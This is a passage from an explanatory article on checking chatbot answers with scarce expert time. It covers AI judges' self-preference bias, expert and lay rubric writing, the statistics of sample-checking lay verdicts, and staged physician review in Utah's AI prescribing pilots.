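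How agreement with experts is defined can matter more than which AI judge is used. In one of the reviewed studies, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

### Models prefer their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own answers to medical questions. Eight models each answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without knowing which model had written which.

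A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To account for this, the researchers compared the place a model gave its own answer with the average place the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The average places below are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other seven gave them |
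| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other models also rated them highly. GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answers near the top, while the other models ranked them in the middle. Someone who used only Sol as a judge would have rated Sol's answers far too highly. This is a practical problem for research because 90 of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed used an OpenAI model as a judge.

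Hiding the names makes almost no difference. The preference was there when the models didn't know who had written each answer, and it shrank by about 8% when the researchers revealed the names. It was just as large when the models ranked the answers without a rubric. Ansari and colleagues think that models respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Models also ranked longer answers higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling in length, though a longer answer may sometimes deserve it.

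Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the results don't show which rankings were right. All seven models could undervalue an answer that a doctor would prefer. But the models ranked answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, and a judge that shares an answer's style is a poor choice for checking it. A user who wants a second opinion on ChatGPT's answer would therefore do better to ask a model from another company.

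### What a second model adds

A second model is most useful for suggesting things to check, such as a warning sign or a legal risk that the reader has never heard of. The tenant could give it her question and the first chatbot's answer, without saying which chatbot wrote it or whether she likes it, and ask what a housing adviser would add or correct. If the second model mentions that losing could make her liable for the landlord's costs, she can look that up.

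A non-expert can ask a second model the original question in a new conversation and compare the two answers. This keeps the second answer independent, because a model that has already read the first answer may follow it.

Disagreement between two models is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is harder to interpret, as it is when a user asks one chatbot the same question several times. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 82 questions and both be wrong on one of those, so about 1% of the shared answers will be wrong. If they have six errors in common, they will agree on 92 questions and both be wrong on six, so about 6.5% of the shared answers will be wrong, which is only about a third lower than each model's 10% error rate.

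Readers can't tell from two matching answers alone whether the models reached them independently or relied on the same outdated rule or mistaken web page. Asking each model for its source helps, because two answers that cite the same page provide only one piece of evidence.

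## How to use a limited amount of expert time

Suppose the volunteer at the tenants' group has put 20 deposit scenarios to five chatbots, five times each, and has 500 answers to judge. A housing lawyer offers eleven hours of help. In *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians took a median of 29 minutes per question to examine GPT-4's medical explanations. At that pace, the lawyer would get through about 23 answers. She can help more by writing criteria for lay raters to apply and then checking a random sample of their verdicts.

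### What experts, lay people and models look for

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that ten professionals (five dietitians and five maths teachers), ten lay people and five language models wrote for the same tasks. The lay people had previously received help from a dietitian, nutritionist, tutor or teaching assistant.

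Each person worked on three scenarios, such as a request for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone. They then read three models' answers and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria and adding new ones. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went through the same two stages in August 2024.

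The dietitians' criteria contained knowledge that wasn't in the request. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian set thresholds of less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and nutrition fact. GPT-4o's criterion required a detailed assessment of the added sugar but included no limit.

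The table gives the average number of criteria per person or model in the nutrition scenarios, before and after they saw any answers.

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the diet is safe | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Whether the answer is understandable | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
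| Visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |

Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users are most useful for judging clarity and presentation. In their study, lay users wrote nothing about whether a diet was safe, and only the dietitians wanted the chatbot to ask questions before they had seen its answers. But after reading the answers, the dietitians also wrote more than twice as many criteria about clarity as the lay users did. The maths teachers did not do the same, and with five people in each group, one dietitian who wrote many criteria could account for much of the difference.

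The models' criteria mostly described what the answers already contained, and the models didn't add any in response to errors. When one answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion ruling out both. One model's criteria required an explanation of the glycemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted the chatbot to avoid. A model that writes criteria after reading an answer may therefore reward that answer's mistakes.

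Szymanski and colleagues propose a workflow in stages:

1. Experts write criteria from the scenario before they see any answers, so that the answers don't influence their standards.
2. Models, also without seeing any answers, add basic checks that a reply covers everything in the request. They can also help people turn vague wishes into statements that a rater can mark.
3. Lay users add criteria about clarity and layout while they try out the system.
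4. If there is time, experts go through some answers slowly, noting errors and omissions instead of giving quick scores.

Nobody has tested this workflow, and the study didn't measure whether any group's criteria led to more reliable scores. But the first stage would take the lawyer only three hours and 20 minutes, if writing criteria for each of the 20 deposit scenarios takes ten minutes. The volunteer could reuse the criteria whenever a company updates its chatbot, whereas the lawyer's verdict on a single answer would be little help in judging the next version.

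### Turning "is this good?" into points

Lay people can use a rubric when its criteria name what to look for, as two criteria from the weight-loss scenario show. A dietitian wrote that the answer "should not include specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting", and anyone can check whether an answer recommends either of those. A model wrote that the response "advises against any potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans", which still needs an expert because the rater has to know which diets are harmful.

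The lawyer might write the following rubric for answers to the tenant whose landlord never protected her deposit. The last column shows the marks for the chatbot's answer that she would get three times the deposit, from the section on checks without an expert.

| Criterion | Points | Who can mark it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says the landlord had 30 days to protect the deposit | +3 | Anyone | Met, +3 |
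| Says the award is between one and three times the deposit | +4 | Anyone | Not met, 0 |
| Warns that a tenant who loses may have to pay some of the landlord's costs | +5 | Anyone | Not met, 0 |
| Promises that the court will award a particular amount | −4 | Anyone | Met, −4 |
| Gives sound advice on whether this tenant should sue | +4 | A housing lawyer | Not met, 0 |

The answer scores −1 out of a possible 16. The third criterion helps lay raters most, because it lets them spot an omission in seconds.

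The lawyer can also split up the last criterion. One part could be "Says the landlord can claim unpaid rent in the same case", which anyone can mark. Some judgements are hard to split up this way, such as whether a letter drafted by the chatbot would weaken the tenant's position, and the volunteer should send those to the lawyer. Leaving them in the rubric as vague criteria would do little good, because raters may interpret them differently or fall back on their overall impression, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out.

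### Rubrics written by physicians and lawyers

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies the same idea to 5,000 health conversations, using rubrics written by physicians, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and a grader marks it as met or not met.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid. Physicians wrote 85% of the criteria, each for a specific conversation, and the rest came from a shared list.

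A model usually does the marking. To test this, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marks with 60,896 marks by physicians and found a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports almost the same result, 0.707, on a sample of 3,000 responses. Random marking would score about 0.5 at best. Where physicians disagreed, a perfect score was impossible because no grader can match two different marks. Both figures cover only the 34 criteria on the shared list, so they don't measure how well GPT-4.1 marks the specific criteria, which are much more numerous. They also don't measure how well lay people would mark either kind.

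The rubrics themselves have weaknesses. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't explain why some points carry more weight than others or link its criteria to medical evidence. *GAPS* proposes a rival method, which generates rubrics from treatment guidelines, but its objection is fair. In the criteria study, one dietitian wanted an answer to set a fluid target in ounces equal to half the person's weight in pounds. Any lay rater can check that arithmetic, but other dietitians might not endorse the rule.

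*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) argues that having a physician write a criterion may guarantee that it is medically correct, but not that it measures quality well. One common fault is bundling several items into one criterion. If a criterion awards 6 points only to answers that mention legal costs, counterclaims and the time limit for suing, an answer that mentions two of the three gets nothing. It would get 4 points if each item were a separate criterion worth 2. Splitting penalties has the opposite effect, because an answer with two of three listed faults would escape an all-or-nothing penalty but lose points under separate ones. When the researchers split bundled criteria, models' scores changed although their answers hadn't. The effect was much smaller on a second set of rubrics and reversed on a third.

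A later set of rubrics avoids both problems. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists at Chinese hospitals wrote criteria that each describe a single behaviour, and linked every medical claim to a source. Three other clinicians checked the evidence, and two more settled disputes. The lawyer could likewise note the relevant section of the Housing Act beside each criterion, so that the volunteer would also know what to recheck if the law changes.

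Scores also depend on the grader. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared GPT-5.1, marking strictly, with a judge that its researchers had adjusted to match physicians. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models tested, and some models ranked differently under the two judges. Lay raters also vary in strictness, so each of the volunteer's raters should mark answers from all five chatbots. Otherwise, a chatbot could come last because its rater was the strictest.

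Most of this evidence comes from medicine. For law, *ExecRubrics* cites PRBench (Akyürek et al., 2025), for which law and finance professionals wrote weighted criteria.

### Checking a sample of the verdicts

Suppose the lay raters accept 430 of the 500 answers and reject 70. The lawyer then checks 60 of the accepted answers and 30 of the rejected ones, chosen at random. The volunteer first shuffles these 90 answers and removes the raters' verdicts, so the verdicts can't influence the lawyer.

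| | Accepted by lay raters | Rejected by lay raters | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All answers | 430 | 70 | 500 |
| Answers the lawyer checks | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Answers she finds wrong | 9 (15%) | 12 (40%) | 21 |
| Estimated wrong answers in all | 430 × 15% = 64.5 | 70 × 40% = 28 | 92.5 |

An estimated 92 or so of the 500 answers (18.5%) were wrong. The lay raters caught 28 of them and also rejected 42 right answers. They accepted about 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so their discrimination is 20 percentage points, the same as the hypothetical reader's in the first section.

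The 23% of checked answers that were wrong (21 of 90) is not a sound estimate of the overall error rate, because it gives the rejected answers too much weight. The lawyer checked 43% of the rejected answers but only 14% of the accepted ones.

To find the margin of error, the volunteer first works out how much uncertainty each group adds. This is the group's share of all answers multiplied by the standard error of its error rate. The last factor under each square root adjusts for the lawyer having checked a sizeable part of the group.

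- Accepted: 0.86 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 60 × (1 − 60/430)) ≈ 3.7 percentage points
- Rejected: 0.14 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 30 × (1 − 30/70)) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The two standard errors combine to √(3.7² + 0.9²) ≈ 3.8 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 7.4 points. The true share of wrong answers is probably between 11% and 26%, or 55 to 130 answers. The share of errors that the lay raters caught is even less certain, at roughly 18% to 45%.

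Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the accepted answers. If the lawyer checked the other 40 rejected answers, the margin would fall only from 7.4 points to 7.2. Checking 180 accepted answers instead of 60 would reduce it to about 3.9.

### Why the accepted answers need checking too

If the volunteer sent the lawyer only the rejected answers, the lawyer would find about 28 errors but miss the other 64 or so, which are among the 430 accepted answers. Nobody could estimate from her results how many errors the accepted answers contain.

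Based on the raters' verdicts alone, the error rate would be 14% (70 of 500 answers). That is fairly close to 18.5%, but only because the raters' two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out, which might not happen with a different set of answers.

At five minutes each, checking 90 answers takes up the lawyer's remaining seven and a half hours. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws*, who had to write down what was wrong with hard exam explanations, took much longer on each one. If the lawyer needed 15 minutes per answer, she could check only 30.

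A sample shows how common errors are but doesn't find them all. About 55 wrong answers probably remain among the 370 accepted answers that the lawyer didn't check. To find some of these, she can write a new criterion for each fault she found, and the lay raters can use the new criteria to recheck the remaining answers. If the criteria catch two-thirds of the errors, the raters will find about 37 of the 55. To measure the improvement, the lawyer would need to check a fresh sample, because she wrote the new criteria to fit the errors in the first one.

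The lawyer will also miss some errors, as the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* did. A second lawyer could independently check 20 of the same 90 answers, which would at least show how often the two agree.

A list of common errors may help experts too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) compiled 20 kinds of error from 68 answers about scientific papers. They then watched ten scientists judge answers about the scientists' own papers. The scientists readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers, and the list seemed to help them spot subtler problems such as made-up information and faulty citations. The study had no comparison group, so some of the benefit may have come from taking a second look.

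### Staged review in Utah

A pilot in Utah uses physicians' time in a similar way. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients submit photographs of their face and basic health information, and the system chooses from a fixed list of treatments for the skin. It doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills. The AI makes the first judgement, as the lay raters do in the deposit example, and physicians check it in three stages.

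| Stage | What a physician does | Effect on errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Can stop an error before it reaches the patient |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews the decisions afterwards | Can find an error, but the patient may have started treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Shows roughly how common errors are |

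Accounts differ slightly on how many patients the second stage covers. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, says it ends at the 500th patient. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a stage of 500 patients, with daily reviews. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser describes it as roughly the next 500 patients after the first 100.

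The early stages are good at revealing common errors. An error that affects one patient in 100 has a 63% chance of occurring among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance of occurring by the 500th. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of occurring by the 500th. If physicians then checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would have an 18% chance each week of seeing the more common error and a 2% chance of seeing the rarer one. The company says it had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, which should have exposed some of the rarer errors.

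In published accounts of the acne pilot, stages end after a certain number of patients. Another Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Legion renews existing prescriptions, also requires the AI to meet a standard before moving to the next stage. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. After that, they check random samples each month. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second.

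Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. That might not be enough to pass Legion's first test, but choosing a first treatment leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing an old one. It would be fairer to compare Nolla's figure with how often clinicians agree with each other. In a third pilot, where an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, according to slides from the State of Utah.

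Disagreements also differ in how much harm they could cause. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the company rated each disagreement for medical risk, and that none of the reported cases was rated above "minor-to-moderate". The lawyer could similarly rate the potential harm of the nine wrong answers that the lay raters accepted. An answer that gives the wrong year for the deposit rules matters much less than one that leads a tenant to miss the deadline for suing.
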